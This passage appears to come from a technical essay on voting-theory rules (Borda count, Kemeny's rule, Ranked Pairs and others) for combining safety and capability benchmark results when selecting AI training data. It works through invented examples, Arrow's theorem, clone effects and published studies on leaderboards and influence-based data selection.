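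The two approaches chose the same top system on GLUE, XTREME and SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. Kendall's tau between the full rankings was 0.92, 0.82 and 0.91, respectively. The rankings differed more further down. On XTREME, for example, the system with the third-highest average came sixth in the other ranking. When the researchers used scores for individual test examples instead of whole tasks, three ways of combining them produced three different winners on eight of nine collections.

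They also tested stability by drawing random subsets of the tasks. The order-based rankings stayed closer to their full-table results than the averages did, though a stable ranking can still be wrong. In a simulation with 20 tasks, they reversed the order of the systems on some tasks. Reversing two to five tasks was enough to ruin the ranking by average, compared with ten or eleven for the best order-based method. However, the reversed tasks generally had wider gaps between systems than the others, which put the average at a disadvantage.

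None of these results directly supports Kemeny's rule, because the researchers didn't calculate Kemeny rankings. They considered this too slow and used the Borda count as an approximation, citing a proof that a Borda order never has more than five times the minimum number of contradictions. In Example Two, the Borda order is well within that limit, with 15 contradictions against a minimum of 12, but the two rules choose different datasets, so the study is better read as evidence about the Borda count. The researchers also overstate the consistency axiom. They write that if one system ranks above another on each of two sets of tasks, it must also do so in the combined ranking, but the 27 benchmarks above are a counterexample.

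### When a majority decides everything

If more than half of the benchmarks give the same ranking, Kemeny's rule returns that ranking and the other benchmarks have no effect. In Example One, the three capability tests determine the ranking, which would be the same if the developer had never run S1 and S2. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argue that this is acceptable in elections but not when the rankings represent different criteria. They say a criterion with 51% of the weight should have about 51% of the influence, not all of it.

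Changing the weights only changes whether the safety tests or the capability tests determine the whole ranking. In Example One, the Kemeny ranking changes from A, B, C to B, C, A once each safety test has more than 1.5 times the weight of a capability test.

The *squared Kemeny rule* is a proposed solution. It minimizes

*w*₁*d*(*r*, *v*₁)² + *w*₂*d*(*r*, *v*₂)² + … + *w*ₙ*d*(*r*, *v*ₙ)².

Squaring penalizes one large disagreement more than several small ones, so the rule tends toward compromise. Kemeny himself suggested this version, as a kind of mean, alongside the usual version, a kind of median. Young and Levenglick dismissed it because it can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. Lederer and colleagues show that the squared version is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, consistency, a continuity condition and, in place of the Condorcet property, a proportionality condition. This last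 condition requires that when there are only two different verdicts, the result agrees with each on a share of the disputed pairs that matches its weight, as closely as rounding allows.

In Example One, the squared rule gives B, A, C a total of 5 and A, B, C a total of 8, so it chooses B. The ranking B, A, C matches the safety tests on A versus B and the capability tests on A versus C. In Example Two, however, P, Q, R still has the lowest total at 24, followed by Q, P, R at 27 and Q, R, P at 28. The squared rule therefore chooses P, which comes last on every refusal test.

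Proportionality is also hard to apply when the developer can choose only one dataset. Suppose capability tests with 60% of the weight rank five datasets in one order, and safety tests with the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The squared rule accepts any ranking that splits the ten pairs in proportion to these weights, agreeing with the capability order on six and the safety order on four. Each of the five datasets comes first in at least one of the 20 such rankings, so the rule doesn't determine which dataset to train on.

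The squared rule doesn't always achieve proportionality either. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) gives an example with seven candidates in which one ranking has 10% of the weight, so its proportional share is two of the 21 pairs. Kemeny's rule returns the exact reverse of that ranking, and the squared rule agrees with that ranking on only one pair. Lederer's alternative, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, agrees with it on four. This rule puts the Borda winner first, removes it, reduces the weight of each verdict according to how much it contributed to that win, and repeats. Lederer mentions AI benchmarks as an application. But a developer who needs only the first place gets the Borda winner, which is B in Example One and Q in Example Two, because the reweighting affects only later places.

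Even a strict guarantee of this kind may give little protection to safety. In Example One, Lederer's condition requires the final ranking to agree with the safety tests on at least one of the three pairs. The ranking A, B, C meets this requirement because it places B above C, and no benchmark ranks C above B. Proportional rules make more sense when there are many decisions to divide among the benchmarks. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), for instance, considers the squared objective for choosing a scoring formula that will rank many batches of options. For a single dataset, a safety floor protects against a bad result on refusals more directly than any of these rules.

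## How adding or removing a dataset changes the choice

In Example One, dataset B dominates C, yet adding C to the candidates changes the Borda count's first choice from A to B. Kemeny's rule avoids this in Example One but not in Example Two. A theorem Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 shows that any ordinal rule that always prevents such effects has some other defect.

### Withdrawing a dataset from the two examples

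Suppose the developer withdraws C because of a problem with its licence. Only A and B remain, and A wins on three of the five benchmarks. In Borda points, B led A by 7 to 6 with C included, but A leads by 3 to 2 without it. Refitting the Bradley–Terry model without C raises A's estimated chance of beating B from 0.42 to 0.60. Each benchmark still ranks A and B in the same order, but withdrawing C removes more of B's wins than A's.

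In Example Two, the Borda ranking is Q, P, R and the Kemeny ranking is P, Q, R. Removing any one dataset leaves two, and both rules then rank those two by majority.

| Dataset withdrawn | Result for the other two | Their Borda order | Their Kemeny order |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q beats R 9–2 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Q | R beats P 6–5 | Reversed | Reversed |
| R | P beats Q 7–4 | Reversed | Unchanged |

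Removing R, which both rules rank last, changes the Borda choice from Q to P. Removing Q changes the Kemeny choice from P, which Kemeny's rule had ranked first, to R, which it had ranked last.

Every rule that follows the majority when only two datasets are left has this problem in Example Two. Whichever dataset wins, the developer can withdraw the one it beats, and the winner then loses to the one that remains. If there is a Condorcet winner and the rule always chooses it, withdrawing a losing dataset can't change the choice, because the winner still beats every other dataset that remains. This is why Kemeny's rule chooses A in Example One with or without C.

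### Arrow's theorem

The theorem concerns five conditions that a developer might want an ordinal rule to meet:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule accepts any combination of verdicts. Three datasets have 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so five benchmarks can produce 371,293 combinations.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of the datasets, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
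- *Weak Pareto*: if every benchmark ranks X above Y, the rule does too.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no benchmark is a dictator. A benchmark is a dictator if the rule ranks X above Y whenever that benchmark does, whatever the others show.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of X and Y depends only on how each benchmark orders X and Y.

Arrow proved that with three or more datasets, no rule meets all five conditions. One proof uses decisive groups of benchmarks. A group is decisive if, for any datasets X and Y, the rule ranks X above Y whenever every benchmark in the group does. Weak Pareto makes the group of all benchmarks decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive benchmark, which is a dictator.

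Example Two shows how a decisive group shrinks. Suppose the capability and refusal tests together are decisive. They all rank Q above R, so the rule must too. If the rule places P above R, it follows the five capability tests over the other six benchmarks, because only those five rank P above R. Otherwise, it places P below Q and follows the four refusal tests over the other seven benchmarks, because only those four rank Q above P. By independence, the rule would follow the same group on that pair wherever the benchmarks placed the third dataset.

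A group of benchmarks that prevails on one pair of datasets prevails on every pair. To see why, suppose the capability tests prevail for P over R and rank the datasets P, R, Q, while every other benchmark ranks R above both P and Q. The rule ranks P above R because the capability tests prevail there, and R above Q because every benchmark agrees. It must therefore rank P above Q, however the other benchmarks order those two. By independence, the capability tests alone decide that pair too, and similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

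Each ordinal rule covered so far violates at least one condition. Pairwise majority violates social ordering because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count, the Bradley–Terry model and Kemeny's rule violate independence. A lexicographic rule that starts with S1 makes S1 a dictator.

Gordienko and colleagues argue for dropping the unrestricted domain condition, because metrics behave systematically and many combinations of verdicts never occur. Pairwise majority can meet the other four conditions if the verdicts are single-peaked, as they are in Example One but not in Example Two.

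### Four kinds of independence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's condition compares what a rule does when preferences change but the list of alternatives stays fixed. This is easy to confuse with immunity to withdrawals. Arrow's own illustration, a candidate who dies after the vote, doesn't fit the condition well, because nobody's preferences need to change when a candidate dies.

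Changing only C's scores can also change the choice between A and B. Suppose C had scored 55 on safety benchmark S1 and 70 on S2, instead of 86 and 80. C would then be last on every benchmark, and A and B would stay in the same order on each one. But the Borda totals would be 8 for A and 7 for B, so the choice would move from B to A.

Suppose a developer recalculates the ranking after each withdrawal, and no withdrawal ever reverses the order of two remaining datasets. Then any two datasets X and Y must always be in the same order as if they were the only candidates, and that order depends only on how the benchmarks rank X against Y. This is Arrow's independence condition, so his theorem also limits how well an ordinal rule can preserve the order of the remaining datasets after withdrawals.

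*Luce's choice axiom*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, requires the ratio of X's probability of being chosen to Y's to stay the same whatever else is available. The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models satisfy the axiom because this ratio is always γ_X/γ_Y. If the Plackett–Luce strengths fitted to Example One stay fixed, A is 0.61 times as likely as B to come first on a benchmark, with or without C. But if the developer withdraws C and fits the model again, the strengths change, the ratio rises to 1.5, and the ranking of A and B reverses.

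*Independence of clones* concerns datasets that are next to each other in every ranking. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines candidates as clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that removing a clone should not affect whether a candidate outside the group of clones wins. If one of the clones would have won, one of the remaining clones should win.

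B and C in Example One are clones, because every benchmark ranks C immediately below B. The Borda count therefore violates Tideman's condition when withdrawing C changes the choice to A. Clones don't have to be similar in any other way, and C trails B by as much as 8 points. Example Two has no clones, so the condition doesn't apply when any of its datasets is withdrawn.

Earlier work attributed some undesirable results in preference training to a violation of Luce's condition. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) discusses these results, which a clone-independent rule would also have prevented.

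Kemeny's rule does meet a weaker requirement called *local independence*. Removing the first or last dataset from a Kemeny ranking leaves a Kemeny ranking of the others. Each contradiction in a ranking either involves the top dataset or is between two of the others. If the others could be reordered to have fewer contradictions among them, putting the same dataset on top would give a better ranking overall, so the original would not have been a Kemeny ranking. The same argument works for the bottom dataset.

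The argument fails for a dataset in the middle of the ranking. In Example Two, when Q is present, moving R above P results in one fewer contradiction on that pair but at least three more on the other pairs. If Q is removed, the same move results in one fewer contradiction and adds none.

This property is useful when a chosen dataset may become unavailable. The economist Maskin notes in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024) that Arrow saw a social ranking as a contingency plan, with the second choice ready if the first isn't feasible. Kemeny's rule supports such a plan. In Example Two, it ranks P first and Q second, and if P becomes unusable, recalculating gives Q. The Borda count ranks Q first and P second, but if Q becomes unusable, recalculating gives R.

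### Rescaled scores, raw means and fixed floors

A method that uses the size of the scores can still violate independence. With min–max rescaling, B averaged 0.81 in Example One and A averaged 0.60. If C is removed, the better dataset on each benchmark gets 1 and the other gets 0, so A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.40. With only two datasets, the rescaled mean is equivalent to a majority vote across benchmarks, so A's 1-point lead on K2 counts as much as B's 28-point lead on S1.

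C affects the choice because it has the lowest score on all three capability benchmarks. With C included, A's leads over B cover only 20%, 14% and 60% of the range on those benchmarks. Without C, each lead covers the whole range. Z-scores have the same problem, since removing C changes A's average to 0.2 and B's to −0.2.

The raw means stay at 63.4 for A and 69.8 for B whether or not C is on the list. Their scores would also stay the same under any other rule that scores each dataset only on its own results. Such a rule doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which covers only rules that ignore the size of the scores.

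Adding or removing a dataset also doesn't affect a fixed safety floor. With a floor of 80 on S1, A fails and B passes whether or not C is included. But if the floor depends on the other candidates, adding or removing one can still change the choice. Suppose the developer accepts any dataset within 5 points of the highest S1 score. Adding a dataset that teaches the model to refuse everything would raise the floor to 95 and exclude B, even if the new dataset then failed an over-refusal test.

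| Rule in Example One | Choice with C | Choice without C |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | A |
| Bradley–Terry model | B | A |
| Mean after min–max rescaling | B | A |
| Kemeny's rule | A | A |
| Mean of raw scores | B | B |
| Fixed floor of 80 on S1 | B | B |

Immunity to withdrawals doesn't make a choice good. Kemeny's rule and the raw mean both ignore C, but they choose different datasets.

### Evidence from model leaderboards

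Gordienko and colleagues looked for such reversals in HELM's results for the 57 subjects of MMLU. In their example, which used questions about world history, they ranked the 15 most accurate models with complete results by average place on accuracy, running time and output length. They then added a version of Llama-2 that was less accurate than all 15. Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude-3-Opus's place on running time relative to GPT-3.5's.

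Reversals like this occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. This shows that average rank is easy to disturb, though a single lost place counts for a lot when there are only three metrics. Llama-2 was also faster than at least one leading model, whereas C is worse than B at everything. In the world history example, the top two models kept their places, so a developer who needed only one winner would have made the same choice.

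Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tested whether rankings are less stable when tasks disagree more. They measured disagreement, which they call diversity, as

D = 1 − 12 Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / [*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)],

where *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s places on all the tasks, and R̄ is the average of those sums. D is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and 1 if the disagreements cancel out completely. With benchmarks as tasks and datasets as models, D is 0.72 for Example One and 0.94 for Example Two.

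One study examined eleven leaderboards that rank models by win rate, which gives the Borda order. For each leaderboard, it took the top 20% of models and searched for the group of lower-ranked models that would most disturb their order if added. A leaderboard's diversity had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of pairs that changed order and 0.50 with the largest move by a single model. On more than half of the leaderboards, some model could move by at least half the length of the list.

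These are worst cases, because the researchers chose the added models to cause as much change as possible. The lists were also short. Seven of the leaderboards had 26 models, so the top 20% was about five models, and half the length of that shorter list was two places. Still, a developer who tests both safety and capability wants benchmarks that measure different things, so with the Borda count they should expect the list of candidates to affect the choice.

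Zhang and Hardt also found a trade-off on seven leaderboards that rank models by average score, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77. Adding a model can't change the order of the other models' averages, so they instead replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls all the models' scores on that task toward the same value, which shrinks the gaps between them but keeps their order.

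In effect, the task gets less weight, in some cases as little as 1% of the original. In Example One, A would overtake B if the same procedure shrank both safety gaps to less than about 16% of their original size. Few developers would consider a refusal test with 84% random labels equivalent to the original test. The experiment is better evidence that averages depend on weights than that they respond to irrelevant changes.

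Rankings based on LMArena users' votes can also change when models are removed. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) removed one family of related models at a time and refitted the Bradley–Terry ranking. Some of the remaining models moved by one to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of comparisons at random explained only part of this movement. None of these studies ranks training datasets, so they don't show how often a developer's choice would change.

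### Near-copies of one dataset

Candidate datasets probably include more near-copies than most leaderboards do. A developer may filter one corpus at several quality thresholds, or mix two sources in several proportions, and enter every version as a candidate. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* points out that AI models are fairly easy to copy and modify slightly. Datasets are even easier, since changing one number in a filter can create a new version.

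Suppose the developer in Example One adds A2, a version of A with a slightly different filter, which scores just below A on every benchmark. A gains five wins over A2, while B gains only two. The Borda totals are then 11 for A and 9 for B, so A wins, although the developer has learned nothing new about how A compares with B. Adding a slightly worse version of B instead would give B 12 points and A 9. The Borda count therefore favors whichever source the developer has experimented with more, if the extra versions are a little worse.

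Adding versions of a dataset can also change the choice under Kemeny's rule. Suppose the developer in Example Two replaces R with four versions that always rank next to each other. Each benchmark that ranks R above P now counts four times in that comparison, while each benchmark still counts once in the comparison between P and Q. Ignoring the order among the four versions, the ranking with P first contradicts 36 verdicts. Placing Q first, then the four versions of R, then P contradicts only 35, so the choice changes from P to Q.

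Noise causes a separate problem, even for a raw mean. If a corpus has several versions, each gets its own chance of a lucky score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* calls this the "lottery ticket" effect. In simulations based on Arena's ratings, adding one identical copy of a model and counting the better result moved some models up seven or more places. The gain was larger when each pair of models had fewer votes.

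The effect could easily mislead a developer. Suppose four versions of one corpus are equally good, and a rival corpus is better than each of them by one standard deviation of the noise in a score. If the errors are independent and normal, a single version would outscore the rival 24% of the time, but at least one of the four would do so about half the time.

### Clone-resistant rules

Ranked Pairs, which accepts majorities from largest to smallest, still chooses P when there are four versions of R. It accepts Q's win over each version (by 7), then P's win over Q (by 3), and skips each version's win over P (by 1). The number of versions doesn't matter because the rule never adds their majorities together.

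The *Schulze method* gets the same result by comparing chains of wins. A chain's strength is its smallest majority. P beats Q by 3 and Q beats R by 7, so the chain from P to R has a strength of 3. The only chain from R to P is R's direct win by 1, so P ranks above R. P also ranks above Q, because P's direct win by 3 is stronger than the chain from Q through R to P, which has a strength of 1. A third clone-independent rule, instant runoff, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places.

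The guarantees apply only to exact clones. Two versions of a corpus may rank next to each other on most benchmarks, but noise or a real difference will often put another dataset between them on others. Delemazure (2026) proves in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that with four or more candidates, all three rules can fail no matter how few voters separate two near-clones. In one example, one of the near-clones wins when both are present, but a candidate outside the pair wins if either is removed.

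The failures seem to be less common in practice. One of Delemazure's collections has 2,581 small elections in which five people ranked four AI-written statements, which is about the size of a small benchmark table. When four of the five people ranked two statements next to each other, removing one of the two left the result unchanged 83% of the time with Ranked Pairs and 71% with the Borda count. In Scottish local elections, the figures for similarly close pairs were 94% and 84%. Delemazure also tested removing losing candidates of any kind. In 95% of the small elections, no such removal changed the Ranked Pairs winner, compared with 78% for the Borda count.

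A developer who wants an ordinal rule and has many versions of the same data therefore has good reason to prefer Ranked Pairs to the Borda count or Kemeny's rule. Ranked Pairs also meets local independence, because no accepted majority goes against the top dataset, so removing that dataset can't affect which of the other majorities would complete a cycle. But all three clone-independent rules choose A in Example One, so a developer who cares about refusals would still need a safety floor.

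### Fixing the list and grouping versions

The simplest safeguard is to fix the list of candidates before running any benchmarks. If a dataset later becomes unavailable, the developer crosses it off the finished ranking without recalculating. This prevents anyone from changing the winner by adding or dropping a weak candidate after seeing the scores. But the developer still has to decide whether C belongs on the original list, and in Example One that decision determines the Borda choice.

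A developer can choose a fixed panel of reference datasets, such as those used for earlier models, and count each candidate's wins against the panel only. Adding or removing a candidate then doesn't change the other candidates' totals. The choice still depends on the panel, but the developer can keep the same panel for years.

Grouping deals with near-copies more directly. The developer chooses one version of each corpus and then compares the corpora. In Example Two, this reduces the four versions of R to one, and Kemeny's rule chooses P again. The developer should group datasets by where the data came from, because being adjacent in the table isn't good evidence that two datasets are related. Delemazure shows that with four candidates, at least one pair must be adjacent in half or more of the rankings, even if the rankings are random.

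Choosing the best version of each corpus by its score would bring back the lottery ticket effect. The developer can avoid this by retraining on the chosen versions with new seeds and comparing corpora using only the new results. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* similarly argues that companies gain no unfair advantage from testing models privately if the public ranking uses fresh votes.

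The same paper proposes asking each company to rank its own models in advance. No model can then score higher than a model its company ranked above it. An extra copy no longer helps, because the company has to decide beforehand which copy to rank highest. A developer could rank the versions of a corpus in the same way, but developers usually test several thresholds because they don't know which is best. A variant of the method suits this case better because it enforces the ranking only when the models' confidence intervals overlap, so a clearly better version can still win.

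Absolute scores are the most complete remedy for reversals caused by adding or removing candidates, but a candidate can still score well by luck. They require weights or thresholds that the developer can defend, though a rough range of weights is sometimes enough, as in Example One.

### When other candidates carry information

Maskin argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict. The best reason for the condition is that it prevents vote splitting, where a candidate who would otherwise win loses first-place votes to a similar one. But it also rules out using other candidates to gauge how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another.

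In Maskin's example, 45% of voters rank three candidates *x*, *z*, *y*, and 55% rank them *y*, *x*, *z*. The Borda count puts *x* first. If the 45% move *z* to last place, Borda puts *y* first, although nobody has changed their order of *x* and *y*. Maskin doesn't regard *z* as a spoiler, because no voter ranks it first. In the first case, the 45% rank *z* between *x* and *y*, which suggests that they see a large gap between the two. If each voter's ratings of the three candidates come from the same symmetric distribution, the expected gap is larger when *z* is in the middle.

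Example One has the same pattern, with B as *x*, C as *z* and A as *y*. C scores between B and A on the two safety benchmarks but below both on the three capability benchmarks. The Borda count therefore gives B a two-point lead on each safety benchmark and A a one-point lead on each capability benchmark. This matches the actual scores, in which B leads by much more on safety than A does on capability. Including the "irrelevant" dataset C helps the Borda count choose B, which also has the higher mean.

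Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, replaces Arrow's condition with a weaker one that allows for the strength of preferences. The Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies this weaker condition along with several others that nearly all voting rules meet. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, while a table of benchmarks has a finite number, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite numbers of voters.

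This is a strong reply when only rankings are available and the candidates are a varied sample. It is much weaker when the list contains near-copies, because five versions of C between B and A would count as five separate signs of a large gap. The inference can also fail with a single dataset. In the earlier variation where C scored 55 on S1 and 70 on S2, A won the Borda count, although B's safety leads over A had not changed. A developer who has the scores can read those leads from the table instead of using C to estimate them.

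## How the rule changes which data is selected: the evidence

In the two invented examples, changing the rule can easily change the winner. In published results, most rules agree when one dataset is clearly ahead, but they start to disagree when the leading candidates are close or the benchmarks conflict.

### Five preference datasets

TuluDPO was the Condorcet winner among the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues tested on a Llama model. They also trained a version of Qwen-2.5-7B on each dataset. The vote counts and partial averages below are recalculated from their published scores.

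On Qwen, TuluDPO beats ORPO on ten of the 14 benchmarks, UltraFeedback on nine with one tie, Code-Preference-Pairs on twelve and HelpSteer on thirteen. It also has the highest mean, 59.56, ahead of ORPO's 58.52. The mean, pairwise majority, Kemeny's rule, the Borda count and the worst-case rule all select TuluDPO for both models, so a developer who can use TuluDPO doesn't need to choose between these rules.

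If TuluDPO is unavailable, perhaps because of its licence, the mean and pairwise majority both select ORPO on Llama. ORPO averages 52.09 and UltraFeedback 51.39, and ORPO scores higher on eight benchmarks, lower on five and the same on one. On Qwen, the choice between the two datasets depends on the rule.

| Rule (Qwen, without TuluDPO) | Choice | Winner against runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 14 benchmarks | ORPO | 58.52 to 58.39 |
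| Mean without the two HumanEval tests | UltraFeedback | 56.95 to 56.79 |
| Mean with the two HumanEval tests merged | UltraFeedback | 57.725 to 57.720 |
| Mean after min–max rescaling | UltraFeedback | 0.78 to 0.58 |
| Worst-case rule | UltraFeedback | 31.04 to 30.61 |
| Pairwise majority and Kemeny's rule | UltraFeedback | 9 to 5 |
| Borda count | UltraFeedback | 33 to 25 |
| Pairwise majority, gaps under 1 point tied | ORPO | 4 to 2 |

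ORPO leads by more than a point on the two mathematics tests and the two coding tests. UltraFeedback leads on nine of the other ten benchmarks, but seven of those leads are smaller than a point. ORPO therefore has the higher mean, even though a developer who counts wins would choose UltraFeedback. HumanEval and HumanEval+ are nearly the same test, and merging them changes which dataset has the higher mean, though only by five thousandths of a point.

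None of this is good evidence that one dataset is better than the other. If each score had a standard deviation of only half a point, and the errors were independent, the difference between the two means would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, which is larger than the actual difference of 0.13. It makes sense to retrain both models with new seeds, or to choose on other grounds, such as whether users care more about code or about following instructions.

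If the developer sets a strict floor, rejecting any dataset that lowers any benchmark score below its value before preference training, all five datasets fail on both models. TuluDPO, for example, lowers the scores on WinoGrande and on MuSR, a reasoning test. On Llama, all five fail even if the developer allows a one-point decline. With 14 benchmarks, almost any dataset will lower at least one score slightly, which is another reason to set only a few floors.

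None of the 14 benchmarks tests refusal, so these results can't show which data the rules would select if the dataset with the best mathematics score produced the least safe model.

### A comparison that includes harmlessness

Some comparisons of safety datasets also measure ordinary abilities. *STAR-1* (2025) fine-tunes reasoning models on about 1,000 safety examples and compares them with models trained on either 1,000 or all 40,000 examples from SafeChain, an earlier dataset. With only two sources, an aggregation rule has little to reorder, and the two versions of SafeChain are the kind of near-copies that can distort a Borda count. Datasets of such different sizes are also difficult to treat equally. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) doubled the number of passes through the STAR-1 data in its own comparison because that dataset is so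 small.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful test. It compares four ways of choosing which preference labels to collect, each limited to 1,800 labels. The first is random selection. Two earlier methods, ActiveDPO and APO, look for informative pairs. The paper's own method, OGC-DPO, also chooses which objective to ask about for each pair. The four resulting sets of labels can serve as candidate datasets.

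In one experiment, the two objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness, and reward models scored the trained models on both.

| Labels selected by | Qwen3.5-9B: average | Qwen3.5-9B: lower score | Llama-3.2-3B: average | Llama-3.2-3B: lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9.37 | 5.43 | 8.27 | 3.79 |
| ActiveDPO | 8.56 | 1.58 | 5.46 | 1.34 |
| APO | 8.61 | 1.96 | 7.87 | 5.30 |
| OGC-DPO | 10.72 | 6.74 | 8.71 | 7.66 |

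The mean and the worst-case rule both choose OGC-DPO for both models. If OGC-DPO is unavailable, both rules choose random selection for Qwen. For Llama, the mean chooses random selection and the worst-case rule chooses APO. The Llama result matches the pattern with TuluDPO, where the rules also agree on the first choice but not on its replacement.

A lexicographic rule that puts harmlessness first would make a much worse choice. With two objectives, the higher score is twice the average minus the lower score, which on Qwen is 15.54 for ActiveDPO and 14.70 for OGC-DPO. Vu and colleagues report that ActiveDPO improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, so its higher score is evidently harmlessness. Assuming the same is true for the other methods, the rule would choose ActiveDPO for a gain of 0.84 points, even though it has the lowest helpfulness score of the four.

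The same reward models supplied the training labels and scored the final models, so the table mostly shows how well each method raised those reward models' scores. A point of helpfulness also may not be comparable to a point of harmlessness. In this real example, though, the choice of rule matters much more than it does between ORPO and UltraFeedback.

### How gradient influence scores work

A developer can select individual examples instead of a whole dataset. Djuhera and colleagues combined parts of all five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix, choosing examples by quality ratings and type of task. UltraMix was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Another approach is to estimate how much each example would help on each benchmark.

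Training on an example *z* moves the model's parameters a small step against the gradient of its loss. If θ is the current set of parameters, η is the step size and ℓ is the loss, the new parameters are

θ − η∇ℓ(*z*).

The loss on a validation question *z*′ then changes by approximately

−η · ∇ℓ(*z*′) · ∇ℓ(*z*),

where the second dot is the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on *z* lowers the loss on *z*′. The more closely they align, the more helpful the example should be.

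LESS, a widely used method, applies this idea to fine-tuning data. It trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the examples, then calculates a gradient for each training example and each validation question. It compresses these gradients by random projection to save memory. Shorter examples tend to have larger gradients, so LESS compares only their directions, using cosine similarity. An example's influence on a task is its average similarity to that task's validation questions.

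The result is a table with a row for each task and a column for each training example. It resembles the developer's table of benchmark scores, but it has hundreds of thousands of candidates, and the rule has to select many of them at once. The scores are also only predictions. The formula considers one small step at a time, and two examples that are each useful may teach the same thing.

### Seven rules on the same data

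*ICONS* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for combining these scores, using LLaVA-665K, a set of 665,000 examples for training models that understand both images and text. Each rule selected 20% of the data, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. They tested each model on ten tasks and divided its score on each task by the score of a model trained on all the data. The table gives the average of the ten ratios for each rule.

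| Rule | Examples selected | Share of full-data performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Highest total influence across tasks | 96.4% |
| Maximum | Highest influence on any one task | 96.1% |
| Sum of z-scores | Highest total after standardizing each task | 96.8% |
| Sum of shares | Highest total after dividing by each task's sum | 95.3% |
| Round robin | Each task picks its best remaining example in turn | 96.7% |
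| Best rank | Highest place on any one task | 97.1% |
| Voting | Most tasks that place the example in their top 20% | 98.6% |

Random selection reached 95.8%. Six of the seven rules did better, most by only about a point. Voting cut the remaining loss from 4.2 points to 1.4 and beat random selection on all ten tasks, so its advantage doesn't depend on how one averages the results.

Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the sum and the maximum to differences in scale. The standard deviation of the influence scores was about 6.5 times as large for MME, a test of visual perception, as for VQAv2, a test of answering questions about images. Adding the raw scores therefore gives MME much more weight in the selection. Averaging benchmark scores that have different units causes the same problem.

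But scale can't be the whole explanation. Z-scores give every task the same spread, and they improved on the raw sum by only 0.4 points. Voting added another 1.8 points. One likely reason is that voting also limits how much an example can gain from a single task. With z-scores, an example that scores extremely high on one task can outrank one that is fairly useful for six, but with voting the first gets one vote and the second gets six.

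The sum of shares probably did badly because the average influence was negative for two tasks, POPE and GQA, which made their totals negative. Dividing by a negative total reverses the order, so the paper's formula favors the examples expected to do the most harm on those two tasks.

Round robin and best rank don't depend on scale, but they select the top-ranked examples for every task, including tasks that need unusual data. Best rank scored 68.4 on LLaVA-W Bench, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 66.1 for voting. Wu and colleagues say that it achieved this by sacrificing performance on the other tasks.

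This means that voting could discard useful safety data. With nine capability tests and one refusal test, an example that teaches the model to decline a dangerous request might get only one vote. Wu and colleagues found many trivial, subjective or repetitive questions among the examples with no votes or one vote, so discarding them made sense for their tasks. A refusal example could get the same low count because only one test measures refusal. None of their ten tasks measured refusal, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety data voting would discard. A developer could avoid the problem by reserving part of the selection for safety examples and using the vote only for the rest.

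### LESS and BIDS

In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with language models. They used LESS, which applies the maximum rule, to select examples from UltraInteract, a dataset for reasoning, mathematics and code. With larger selections, LESS did worse on average across seven benchmarks than choosing examples at random.

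| Share of data selected | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

LESS chose more examples for MMLU than for any other benchmark because MMLU had the highest influence scores. Yet when LESS selected 10% of the data, Llama-3-8B's average MMLU score was 64.7, slightly below the 64.9 with random selection. High influence was therefore a poor guide to how much the model could still improve.

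Answer length explains part of this. Across six of the seven benchmarks, those with shorter answers had higher average influence (correlation −0.77), and MMLU has the shortest answers. The pattern mostly disappeared among questions within the same benchmark. A high score may therefore partly reflect the test's format, which an aggregation rule can correct only if it adjusts for format differences.

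The paper's own method, BIDS, first converts the influence scores for each validation question to z-scores. It then selects examples one at a time. At each step, it compares each remaining example's influence on every validation question with the average influence of the examples already selected, and adds the example with the largest excess on any single question. For instance, if the examples selected so far help little with instruction following, one that helps with it is more likely to be added.

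With 10% of the data, choosing examples by their highest raw influence on any question gave an average of 45.0. Using z-scores raised it to 45.6, and building the selection step by step raised it to 46.0. Adding the raw scores gave 44.6. With Mistral-7B-v0.3, BIDS also matched or beat LESS at all three sizes, by up to 1.1 points.

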